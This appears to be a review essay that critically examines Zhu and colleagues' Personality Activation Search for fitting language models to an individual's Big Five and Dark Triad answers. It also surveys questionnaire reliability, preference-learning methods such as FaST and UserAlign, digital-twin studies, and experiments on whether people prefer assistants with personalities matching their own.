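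Personalized Soups deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. It needs nineteen trained models, but a developer trains them once, and each new user requires only a merge. It uses no information about Ruth except her trait scores, yet it gets 4.98, while few-shot prompting of the same small model with all 120 answers gets 5.96. Most of what these methods learn about a person may therefore already be in the trait averages, which makes the missing comparison with simple averaging more serious.

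The choice of *K*, the number of heads to steer, made little difference over a wide range:

| Heads steered (*K*) | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five total, 8B | 4.53 | 4.47 | 4.41 | 4.82 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that information about personality is concentrated in a small share of the heads and that steering 48 heads adds noise. That is plausible, but steering twice as many heads at the same strength also makes the total intervention larger, and they don't say whether they searched for a new *α* at each *K*.

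### The comparison with GPT-4o

Zhu and colleagues say in the introduction that PAS on the 8-billion-weight model "even outperforms" GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. On the Big Five, the claim rests on a lead of 0.01 over GPT-4o with few-shot prompting (4.41 against 4.42). A lead that small is a tie, given 300 test people and no error bars. GPT-4o was closer to the person on conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, and PAS was closer on agreeableness and openness.

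Even the tie depends on *K*, the number of heads. The scores at *K* = 24 are identical to the headline scores on the 300 test people, so Zhu and colleagues seem to have chosen *K* using the same people they reported results for. With 12 heads, PAS would have lost, 4.47 to 4.42. In PAS's favor, GPT-4o's score would worsen to roughly 4.7 if its refusals counted as neutral answers.

With the Dark Triad included, GPT-4o clearly outperforms PAS, totaling 6.81 over eight traits against 8.89 for PAS. Nearly all of the difference is in narcissism (0.76 against 1.85) and psychopathy (0.83 against 1.67). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute it to the difficulty of fitting such traits in smaller models, but the published version still includes the claim that PAS outperforms GPT-4o.

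PAS had only 18 Dark Triad statements for fitting. If the procedure was the same, each probe learned its 128 weights from about 22 texts, and the developer ranked 1,024 heads on the remaining 14. With so few texts, the ranking is close to random.

Some models also appear to have ignored individual differences altogether. Given a written personality description, GPT-4o had errors of 1.17, 2.04 and 2.00 on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Llama-3-8B had errors of 1.17, 2.04 and 2.01 with the same method, and 1.16, 2.03 and 2.00 with few-shot prompting. Because the errors across 300 people were so similar for different models and prompts, each model probably gave everyone much the same answers, perhaps by denying anything unpleasant. Safety training would produce that pattern, and PAS, with errors of 1.85 and 1.67, only partly overcomes it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly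 reports that steering made a Llama model worse at showing a psychopathic trait, although it worked well on other safety-relevant behaviours.

PAS's lead over few-shot prompting shrinks from 1.55 to 0.47 as the Llama model grows. With few-shot prompting, the Big Five error falls from 5.96 on the small Llama to 5.21 on the large one, and to 4.42 on GPT-4o. With PAS, it rises from 4.41 to 4.74 between the two Llamas. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt less readily to one individual because their training is broader. However, they ran the 70-billion-weight model in compressed form, and it has about five times as many heads as the small one, so 24 may be too few for it. Developers also can't apply PAS to closed models.

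### Whether DPO and PPO were fair baselines

Personality Activation Search beat DPO and PPO by the largest margins in the paper, but these comparisons are the least informative. Zhu and colleagues trained both for 250 steps with a batch size of 16, which is 4,000 examples per person, or about 33 passes through each person's 120 answers. A model should know the answers quite well after that much training, yet both methods did worse than answering "3" to every question would if answers were evenly spread across the scale.

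Part of the problem with DPO was its training data. Pairs of opposite answers teach the model whether a statement fits a person, but little about how well it fits. Zhu and colleagues also dropped every neutral answer, since "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" has no opposite. The model was therefore never trained on an example in which the middle option was right, although the test counts every point of distance. Pairing each answer with a near miss, such as "Moderately Accurate" with "Very Accurate", would have matched the training to the test much better.

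PPO was trained directly on the test measure, since its penalty is the quantity that the Aligned Score averages. It still came last, so it most likely didn't learn much, perhaps because its learning rate was about 35 times smaller than DPO's. A score for the unfitted Llama model would show whether PPO changed the model at all, but the main results don't include one.

Plain Q-LoRA training scored 5.04, better than DPO and PPO, which both scored over 7.4. Zhu and colleagues also used Q-LoRA to implement DPO and PPO, so all three methods trained the same kind of add-on matrices in the same model, with different training objectives. The poor DPO and PPO scores therefore come from how those two methods were set up, and are little evidence about training weights for an individual in general. On both Llama models, few-shot prompting also easily beat DPO and PPO, although Zhu and colleagues conclude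 that methods with access to the model's internals beat prompting.

In the questionnaire results, PAS beats full fine-tuning by about a tenth. Even that margin is uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues give no training settings for the four ordinary methods, and full fine-tuning on 120 examples can easily go wrong if poorly tuned.

### Time and memory

PAS has a stronger case on cost. Fitting one person takes only a few hundred runs of short texts, some small probes and the search for *α*. Zhu and colleagues measured time and memory for fitting one person with 120 answers, relative to PAS:

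| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PAS | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Q-LoRA | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| LoRA | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Prompt-tuning | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| DPO | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| PPO | 4.9 | 7.3 |

According to the abstract, PAS takes a fifth of the time of DPO, and according to the introduction, it takes a sixth of the time of DPO and PPO, but the measured ratio for DPO is closer to a quarter. Oddly, DPO used four times as much memory as Q-LoRA, even though it was run with Q-LoRA.

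A saving of this size is useful but not decisive. If fine-tuning for every user is too expensive, a method that takes a third of the time would still be expensive, whereas prompting is almost free. PAS needs very little storage. It may store closer to 3,000 numbers per person (24 heads with 128 each) than the 1,000 that Zhu and colleagues give, but either is negligible next to the model's 8 billion weights.

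### Written scenes and reasoning problems

The scene-writing test checks whether a fit made from ticked boxes carries over to ordinary prose. Comparing GPT-4o's grades for each method's scenes gives wins, ties and losses for PAS. On Llama-3-8B the results were:

| PAS against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| DPO | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| Personality Prompt | 31% | 40% | 29% |
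| Few-shot prompting | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| Full fine-tuning | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| LoRA | 43% | 33% | 24% |

Zhu and colleagues' claim that PAS "significantly outperforms" the baselines is hard to accept for few-shot prompting. The main text mentions five test people, which at 180 statements each would give about 900 comparisons. With that many, two equally good methods would split 31% to 27% by chance roughly one time in nine. The appendix describes the set-up with only one person, which would make the result even weaker.

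These results also differ from those of the questionnaire. Full fine-tuning matched people's answers far better than DPO did, with an Aligned Score of 4.89 against 7.45, yet in the scenes PAS beat full fine-tuning more often than it beat DPO. So a lower Aligned Score did not reliably mean more fitting prose. One possible reason is that DPO and PPO trained the models only on very short replies, which left their longer writing mostly unchanged.

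Three human judges, who rated scenes blind for three of the test people, favoured PAS as GPT-4o did, but by a much wider margin. They preferred PAS to DPO in 75% of cases. Against few-shot prompting, they preferred PAS in 41% of cases and few-shot prompting in 21%. The figures were nearly the same when judges rated scenes from models fitted to their own answers. The judges weren't fully independent of GPT-4o, because their training included its ratings of 30 example cases. Length doesn't explain the preference, since PAS scenes were on average about as long as those from the other methods.

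Zhu and colleagues also checked whether steering damages a model's other abilities. They steered Llama-3-8B towards high or low conscientiousness and tested it on eight sets of reasoning problems. On 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the unsteered model got 73.47% right, compared with 74.15% when steered towards high conscientiousness and 72.75% when steered towards low. The gain is nine more correct answers, which is too few to support their description of the reasoning as significantly enhanced.

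Still, the conscientious version beat the careless one on all eight sets, by between 0.7 and 3.5 percentage points. This is harmless for Ruth, because a model that mirrors her gets slightly better at solving problems. A careless user would get an assistant that is slightly worse at arithmetic, which no one wants. The experiment used a strength of only 1 in each direction, but the search allows up to 10, so the effect of steering as strongly as real fitting might require is unknown.

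### Later methods

All of these results come from models released in 2024. Searches up to October 2026 found no PAPI scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, and no later steering method that fits a single person's inventory answers. Such scores or methods may exist, but PAS has no well-known successor on its own benchmark.

Work on steering personality has instead concentrated on displaying traits. *PERSONA* (2026), which also uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, combines activation vectors to control a model's personality while it runs. In its evaluation, GPT-4o rates how strongly a reply shows a given trait from 1 to 5, and higher is better. Zhu and colleagues aim to match the user's traits, so a model that scored 5 on extraversion would succeed in *PERSONA*'s evaluation but be a poor match for someone who is moderately outgoing.

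The newer *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering with prompting. It trains its steering to copy what a prompt does to a model's activations, and lets the steering strength vary from one activation to the next. Varying the strength clearly helped on every model tested, compared with constant steering at a single layer. The best version, which steers all layers, showed the requested traits better than prompting did on all three models, and a constant-strength version did so on two. PAS varies its strength between people but keeps it constant for each person, so it may miss some of this gain.

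Other evidence is less favourable. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) introduces an unrelated method that is also abbreviated PAS. That method did not consistently do better than examples in the prompt, and the paper recommends using both together. Zhu and colleagues did not test that combination, but a developer could easily try it by putting Ruth's answers in the prompt and steering the model as well.

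Most methods for fitting a model to an individual use data other than personality inventories. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, surveys methods that learn a compact numerical representation of each user from past interactions, train a small LoRA add-on per user, or place the user's history in the prompt. She argues that prompting suits immediate context, while training suits stable, long-term preferences and can change behaviour more deeply. Personality traits are about as stable as anything a developer could know about a user, so by her argument training should suit them better. Zhu and colleagues' results support this only weakly, since GPT-4o with a prompt did as well on the Big Five as any fitted model. FaST and UserAlign, two later methods that fit individuals, use a small number of answers about preferences.

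## How many answers are needed and how much they predict

Zhu and colleagues fitted each person's model on 120 inventory answers. A developer may need fewer to measure five traits, but even 120 may be too few to predict what the person would say about anything else. How precisely a questionnaire measures a trait depends largely on its length, and the Spearman-Brown formula from 1910 estimates the effect of adding or removing questions. Finding out how much the trait then predicts requires experiments.

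### Reliability and questionnaire length

Suppose Ruth answers 24 statements about conscientiousness and then another 24 that measure it equally well. Her two scores will differ somewhat, because each answer also depends on her mood and how the statement is worded. The correlation between two such scores across many people is the questionnaire's reliability. It runs from 0 (the scores are pure noise) to 1 (they contain no error).

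The Spearman-Brown formula predicts reliability from the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between any two of them, *r*:

reliability = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If every answer is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the sum of *k* answers has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs of answers adds *r*. The sums for two separate sets of *k* statements have a covariance of *k*²*r*. Dividing this covariance by the variance gives the formula.

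Statements about a broad trait correlate only weakly with each other, and 0.2 is a reasonable value for *r*. The table shows the formula's results for questionnaires of different lengths, assuming 5 to 10 seconds per answer. The margin of error is a 95% range in standard deviations, the usual unit for differences between people. The last column shows the correlation a researcher would observe between the imperfect score and some behaviour if the trait itself correlated 0.3 with that behaviour.

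| Statements per trait | Total for the Big Five | Minutes | Reliability | Margin of error | Observed correlation (true value 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1–2 | 0.33 | ±1.6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 20 | 2–3 | 0.50 | ±1.4 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 50 | 4–8 | 0.71 | ±1.0 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 120 | 10–20 | 0.86 | ±0.7 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 300 | 25–50 | 0.94 | ±0.5 | 0.29 |

If Ruth scores one standard deviation above average on 24 statements, her true position is probably between the 60th and the 96th percentile. With two statements, the range would start at about the 27th percentile, so a developer couldn't be sure that she is more conscientious than most people. Going from 24 to 60 statements barely changes the last column, so 120 answers, 24 per trait, are about enough to measure five broad traits.

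A questionnaire can also reach high reliability by asking nearly the same thing twice. Two near-synonyms that correlate 0.6 have a combined reliability of 0.75, higher than ten varied statements reach in the table, but they cover only a small part of the trait. Anyone writing a very short inventory therefore has to choose between consistent scores and broad coverage.

Even reliable trait scores change over time. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave about a thousand Americans a 44-statement Big Five inventory twice, two weeks apart. On a five-point scale, people's trait scores differed by an average of 0.30 points between sittings. No fitted model can be expected to match a person's scores more closely than that. The PAPI data include only one sitting, so this limit can't be estimated from them.

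A program could also ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Once Ruth has said that she prefers to be alone and doesn't love large parties, her response to "Avoid crowds" would add little, so the program could show her a statement about assertiveness instead. How many questions this saves depends on how predictable the skipped answers are.

### Learning preferences directly from choices

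An inventory is an indirect way to find out what kind of reply someone wants. A developer could instead show the user some replies and ask which is best. FaST, a method from Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), does this with a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with three or four possible replies.

First, GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the replies differ, such as humour or detail. A small language model then scores every reply on every feature from 1 to 5. The only thing the method learns about a user is one weight per feature. The value of reply *a* to user *u* is the weighted sum

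*R*ᵤ(*a*) = Σ *λ*ᵤ,*f* · score*f*(*a*)

and the probability that the user picks *a* is exp(*R*ᵤ(*a*)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the replies on offer. Say Ruth's weights are −0.2 for humour and 0.3 for detail. A joking, brief reply (5 for humour, 2 for detail) is worth −0.4 to her, and a sober, fuller one (1 and 4) is worth 1.0. The model would expect her to choose the sober one about 80% of the time. Fitting means finding the weights that make her actual choices most probable. Finally, the program generates new replies, ranks them by *R*ᵤ and trains the user's copy of the assistant on the ranking.

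Thonet and colleagues tested this on two datasets of their own. One has ten fantasy role-playing characters choosing among three actions in 129 situations, and the other has eight users choosing among four explanations for each of 100 questions. They trained on half the questions (64 and 50) and measured how often each method predicted the choices on unseen questions. The figures below are for the small model Phi-4-Mini.

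| Method | Fantasy characters | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| All the user's choices in the prompt | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Reward model with all weights fine-tuned | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| FaST's 20 weights | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The fine-tuned reward model got at least 96% of its training choices right, so it had mostly memorized them. FaST has only 20 numbers to adjust, which protects it from this and makes it fast to fit. Fitting the weights for all eight explanation users took seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while the fine-tuned model took 50 minutes on a graphics chip. On the explanation data, accuracy held up with as few as 16 choices per user.

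The result with 16 choices is less impressive than it looks because none of the users were real. GPT-4o wrote the fantasy characters and made every choice in both datasets. The eight explanation users are the eight combinations of level, length and tone that Jang and colleagues used, so three well-chosen questions could in principle identify any of them. Real people's tastes vary in more ways and are less consistent. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are simple and propose a study with human participants. They didn't compare FaST with a model trained on everyone's pooled choices. That comparison matters for the fantasy data, where some actions may appeal to nearly every character.

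When the fitted assistants wrote new replies, a language model judge preferred the best-scoring FaST version to the unfitted model in 77% of comparisons. GPT-4o, given a plain description of the user, won 95%. Part of that gap comes from GPT-4o being much larger than the 3-billion-weight model that FaST trained, but a user who can describe what they want may not need a questionnaire.

Learning from choices can help most with users like Grog, a half-orc barbarian among the fantasy characters. None of the actions GPT-4o had written suited his aggressive style well, and even the ones he chose scored 2.87 out of 5 for fit, against an average of 3.46. FaST learned his preferences from those choices and generated actions that scored 3.30. Grog is only one invented character, but he is the kind of atypical user that PAPI's test set tends to leave out.

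### Adaptive questions with real users

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested their method, UserAlign, with people. It doesn't train anything, but generates a pool of replies to one request, asks the user to compare pairs of them, and returns the best.

The program represents each reply as a point in a 64-dimensional space (512 dimensions for images) and the user's taste as an unknown direction in that space. If the user prefers reply A to reply B, the program discards every direction that would rank B above A. It then pairs the reply that currently looks best with the one that could outscore it by the most under any remaining direction. It stops when no other reply could outscore the current best by more than a set amount.

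This works quickly because the program treats every answer as free of error. The Spearman-Brown calculation instead assumes that a single answer is mostly noise. Pădurean and colleagues justify treating answers as error-free by arguing that people have clear and stable wishes within a short session about one task. That is reasonable for choosing a dinner, but less so for measuring a lasting trait.

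They recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half followed their own taste and half played an assigned persona. Each person answered a fixed number of comparisons, then judged the selected reply against the model's default reply without knowing which method had selected it. These are the shares of wins over the default for people who followed their own taste:

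| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Randomly chosen pairs | Random reply from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food suggestions | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

Most of the improvement came from asking people any questions at all. Five comparisons of randomly chosen pairs raised the win rate from 44% to 73%, and choosing the pairs with UserAlign added another six points. UserAlign beat random pairs in every setting, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so none of its four advantages is clearly more than chance. Its lead was larger (6 to 11 points) among people playing a persona, whose wishes were presumably clearer.

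UserAlign also treats each request separately, so Ruth would have to make another five comparisons for her next request. An inventory takes longer at first, but she fills it in only once, and the developer can use it for every later request to the extent that her traits are relevant.

### When other users' data help

A system can get by with few answers from Ruth if it has already learned from other people how replies differ in ways that matter. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out when this succeeds. In his model, the value of reply *a* to request *x* for user *i* is

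*R*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) = ⟨*λ*ᵢ, *φ*(*x*, *a*)⟩

where *φ* is a list of features that all users share and *λ*ᵢ is the list of weights user *i* puts on them. FaST has the same structure, but its features come from a prompt. Here the system has to learn both *φ* and the weights from users' choices.

The system's mistakes about a feature show up only in the choices of people who care about that feature. If every user ignores formality, their choices can't be used to check whether the system measures formality correctly. Kang's condition, user diversity, requires that users' weights together cover every direction in which a mistake could change the best reply. This is guaranteed if the average of *λ*ᵢ*λ*ᵢᵀ over users has full rank, meaning that no direction has zero weight for everyone.

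Kang measures success by regret, the value users lose when the system doesn't pick the best reply for them. If the diversity condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate stays bounded however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for a broad class of learners. Kang concludes that diversity is necessary and sufficient for efficient personalization.

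The proofs need two further assumptions. The restrictive one is that, for every user and almost every request, the best reply beats the second best by at least some fixed margin. It fails when a user is torn between two good replies. Kang defends it by noting that annotators often disagree on close comparisons anyway.

The theorem may also depend on diversity less than Kang suggests. His result for learning from stored data has a similarly fast rate but is stated with only the technical assumptions, not diversity. That makes sense, because if two models assign almost the same value to every reply for every user, and the best reply is always better by a clear margin, both models must pick the same one. The same reasoning seems to apply to the live version, in which case the diversity condition would hold whenever the other assumptions do. Kang's main simulation doesn't settle this, since it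 only uses an instance where the condition holds.

The result also concerns long-run rates and does not establish how many questions one new user would need to answer. The simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices each, although most of the regret came early. For personality alignment, the result is mainly relevant as a warning about fixed features. A Big Five inventory fixes in advance the five dimensions used to describe people. If the replies people want depend on something else, such as how much they already know about the subject, more inventory answers won't reveal it. Kang also notes that non-personalized models often match or beat personalized ones in empirical studies.

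### Predicting a person's other answers

Researchers have begun to test prediction more broadly by building "digital twins", language models that answer new questions as a particular person would. Because twins imitate people, good results would not show that they are good assistants. But if a profile can't predict what someone thinks, it probably won't help much in working out what they need.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced the main public dataset, which contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions. Each person answered them over four sessions, taking 2.42 hours in total on average. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that 279 of the questions are personality items covering 26 traits and similar constructs, and that the rest cover demographics, reasoning, economic preferences and pricing. Digital twins built from these answers were about 72% accurate on held-out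 questions, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieve when repeating their own answers.

The first test, though, had no comparison with a model given only demographic details such as age, sex and income. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) added one in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring algorithms, and put the same questions to each person's twin. GPT-4.1 answered as the twin, with the person's complete earlier answers in its prompt.

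Their accuracy measure divides the average gap between twin and person by the length of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1. On a five-point scale, this converts directly into the average gap that PAPI's Aligned Score uses, so the table gives both. The correlation measures how well the twins rank people on the same question.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Same, as a gap on a five-point scale | Correlation |
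|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.01 | 0.20 |

Peng and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model more than 500 of that person's answers, over half of them about personality. The twins were 0.002 more accurate than a model given 14 demographic facts, which was not distinguishable from zero. Their gain over a model given no information about the person was about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. A model given the true population average for each question might have done better than all of these, since the twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation.

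The personal data did help to tell people apart, raising the average correlation from 0.15 to 0.20. Some questions improved much more. For how strongly people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographics to 0.56 with the full answers, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. This can happen because a twin can correctly rank one person as feeling less in control than another and still place both a point too high. For an assistant, the ranking may be more useful than the exact scores, but an average correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

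The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the person they were imitating. Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they reached was 0.23. Predictions were better on outcomes about personality, conflict and helping others, and worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. A summary a tenth as long as the full record, with percentile ranks in place of the individual Big Five answers, worked about as well, which is some evidence that a trait profile keeps most of the useful information in the separate answers.

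Park and colleagues got better results. They had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave them surveys, and simulated each person with Claude Opus 5.5, a far newer model than GPT-4.1. They tested the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, as well as on Big Five scores and five games played for real money. The survey column below shows the share of answers matched exactly. The other columns show average errors, on a five-point scale for the Big Five and a 0–1 scale for the games.

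| Basis of the prediction | Social survey | Big Five error | Money games error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer or sample average | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Surveys | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Since people matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, there were about 20 points to gain over the most common answer. Surveys gained half of them, and surveys plus the interview gained two thirds. On the Big Five, Park and colleagues withheld all the person's answers about the trait they were predicting, which makes it a harder test than PAPI's, and the combined data still closed about half the gap between the sample average and a retest. (They also report high correlations, up to 0.86, but even demographics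 alone reached 0.73 while doing no better than the average on error. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier version of the study correlated answers across questions within each person. On that measure, a typical person's profile already scores well.)

The two studies' results probably differ mostly because Park and colleagues' known answers were closer to the questions being predicted. They predicted some social-survey answers from others, which they call "predicting like with like", even after removing questions that overlapped too much. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method with no language model, reached 72.6% by learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. Peng and colleagues asked about topics far from anything their participants had answered before. The newer model may also matter. Given both kinds of data, Park and colleagues' simulations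 agreed with the real person more often (73%) than with a simulation that knew nothing about that person (64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found.

The games gave the least encouraging result for anyone hoping that a profile predicts conduct. Players decided how much money to give away or entrust to a stranger. These choices have consequences, and no prompted simulation predicted them meaningfully better than guessing the sample average. People's choices were fairly stable over two weeks, so they could in principle be predicted, but the model couldn't do it from people's accounts of themselves.

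### An inventory as the only input

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report a test with a Big Five inventory alone, so the value of a 10-to-20-minute inventory has to be inferred from their results. Such an inventory measures five traits well and should also predict answers to similar statements, which the PAPI results partly support. Peng and colleagues' twins had more than twice as many personality answers as an IPIP-NEO-120 provides, plus more than 200 others, but on unfamiliar topics they were no more accurate than a model with 14 demographic facts. An inventory alone is unlikely to do better on those topics.

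A trait profile also lacks most of the information accommodation needs. Ruth's profile might help an assistant guess that she would rather skip the industry dinner, but it doesn't include her job, whether she wants a promotion, or who else will be there. Gârbacea adds that people's preferences change with the task, its urgency and their expertise, and that the same person may want different replies when browsing than when making a critical decision. A single set of trait scores doesn't reflect these changes.

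With the same 10 to 20 minutes, a developer could probably learn more by asking fewer trait questions and using the remaining time to have users choose between sample replies. Answering fifty statements takes about 4 to 8 minutes. The shorter questionnaire lowers reliability from 0.86 to 0.71, but in the earlier example this reduces the observed correlation only from 0.28 to 0.25. Pădurean and colleagues' sessions, which included 10 or 20 comparisons and a final round of judging, took about seven and a half minutes.

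Talking may be an even better use of the time. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, the simulations matched 67.1% of social-survey answers, compared with 69.4% using the whole interview and 60.4% using demographics. About a fifth of the interview therefore gave roughly three quarters of the gain over demographics, although a random fifth of a long conversation covers more subjects than a short interview would. An assistant that talks with its user every day could collect as much information without a questionnaire, and could even infer the user's traits from the chats.

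## Experiments that pair people with assistants of similar or different personality

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with a person's answers. To learn whether people like an assistant fitted to them, or work better with it, researchers have to observe people using assistants with different personalities. They have run only a few such experiments, and the results give little support to simple matching on traits.

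Psychologists have two competing hypotheses about which people suit each other. According to the similarity hypothesis, people are drawn to others who share their traits, attitudes and values. According to the complementarity hypothesis, they get on better with someone who differs from them in a useful way, as when a talkative person is paired with a good listener. A reserved user would be better matched with a reserved assistant under the first hypothesis and an outgoing one under the second.

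Researchers tested whether people prefer computers with similar or complementary personalities long before chatbots could hold a conversation, and those studies are now mainly of historical interest. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) credits Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee with early evidence for similarity. In their 2000 experiment with computer-generated speech, people preferred a computer personality like their own. In the same year, Katherine Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer on-screen characters whose personality complemented theirs. Nass worked on both studies, so rival laboratories can't explain the disagreement. In 2021, Peter Ruijten found that dominant people gave better ratings to a dominant restaurant-ranking system and submissive people to a submissive one, but matching did not make the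 system more persuasive.

### Three raters and an assistant fitted to each

Zhu and colleagues ran one short test of fitted assistants with people. Three raters filled in the IPIP-NEO-120, and the researchers used Personality Activation Search to fit a copy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each of them. The raters then compared the fitted and unmodified models' replies to 300 general questions from the LIMA dataset, without knowing which model had written which reply. They preferred the fitted model's reply in 38% of comparisons and the unmodified model's in about 31%, and called the other 31% ties. In their discussion of the test, Zhu and colleagues answer "Certainly" to the question of whether such an assistant is a good one.

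A lead of seven points doesn't justify that word. The number of comparisons is unclear. If each rater judged all 300 questions, the fitted model won about 342 times and lost 279 times, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ninety. If the raters split the 300 questions, the fitted model won about 114 times and lost 93 times, and equally good models would produce a gap that large one time in seven.

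The test had only three raters, which matters more than the number of questions. Two were graduate students in computer science and the third was a psychologist who worked as a university counsellor, all between 25 and 35. A sample this small can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is. The instructions also asked raters to judge relevance, coherence and alignment with their personal values. A rater who follows the last instruction gives credit for resemblance itself, although the test was meant to measure the value of resemblance.

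As a control, Zhu and colleagues reflected each rater's questionnaire scores around the midpoint of the scale, so that a 4 became a 2, and fitted another assistant to this inverted profile. The raters liked this assistant less than the matched one, which rules out the possibility that steering makes replies more attractive regardless of its direction.

However, it doesn't show that similarity was the reason. Ruth's opposite is careless as well as sociable, and few people want a careless assistant. A diligent, kind and calm rater would be comparing an assistant with those same traits to a sloppy, cold and anxious one, and most other people would also prefer the first. A better control would have given each rater an assistant fitted to one of the other two raters. If the raters had liked it as much as their own, the traits would explain their preference, rather than the match.

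The raters' preferences may not have differed much from person to person. Zhu and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 between evaluators, and 0.85 when evaluators judged models fitted to themselves, which is higher than it should be if people wanted different things from an assistant. But they give these figures for "five evaluators" and describe three elsewhere, and it isn't clear which of the tests the figures cover.

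### An outgoing or a reserved assistant

Eder and colleagues ran a much larger test on a single trait, extraversion. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 UK adults and measured the trait with the twelve extraversion statements in the Big Five Inventory-2. Each person also rated four statements on one of five debate topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or the value of space exploration, and then discussed the topic with OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat for three to five minutes.

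Half the participants, chosen at random, got an outgoing assistant and the other half got a reserved one. Within each group, the assistants were randomly instructed to argue for or against the motion. Afterwards the participants rated the assistant on five-point scales and answered the opinion questions again. Eder and colleagues had preregistered their predictions that people would prefer outgoing assistants, assistants as outgoing as themselves, and assistants that shared their opinion.

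On average, people rated the outgoing and the reserved assistant nearly the same for competence (3.90 and 3.82), trust (3.42 and 3.37) and persuasiveness (3.63 and 3.58). They rated the outgoing one clearly warmer (3.42 against 3.03), exchanged slightly more messages with it, and were more satisfied with it (3.60 against 3.37). Eder and colleagues call the difference in satisfaction not significant, but in their regression table it is 0.23 points with a standard error of 0.065, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

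To test for matching, they fitted an equation of this form to each kind of rating:

rating = *a* + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃*RE*

*R* is 1 for the reserved assistant and 0 for the outgoing one, and *E* is the person's extraversion on a scale from −2 to +2. The last term matters here, because *b*₃ measures how much the effect of a reserved assistant depends on who is using it. Under similarity, it should be negative. For trust, the fitted equation is

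trust = 3.43 − 0.07*R* − 0.04*E* + 0.23*RE*

If Ruth's extraversion is −1, the equation predicts that she will rate her trust in the outgoing assistant at 3.47 and in the reserved one, which matches her, at 3.17. For someone at +1, it predicts 3.39 for the outgoing assistant and 3.56 for the reserved one. The table gives predictions calculated the same way for the other ratings. Its last two columns show the rating for a matching assistant minus the rating for a non-matching one, averaged over people one point above and one point below the middle of the scale.

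| Rating | Outgoing assistant's lead among introverts (−1) | Outgoing assistant's lead among extraverts (+1) | Effect of matching extraversion | Effect of matching opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.27 | −0.09 | −0.18 | +0.43 |
| Trust | +0.30 | −0.16 | −0.23 | +0.53 |
| Satisfaction | +0.41 | +0.05 | −0.18 | +0.36 |
| Persuasiveness | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.52 |

Matching the user's extraversion lowered every rating, including satisfaction and trust, though the drop in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. It had no detectable effect on the number of messages people sent. Zhu and colleagues had expected personality alignment to raise satisfaction, trust and engagement.

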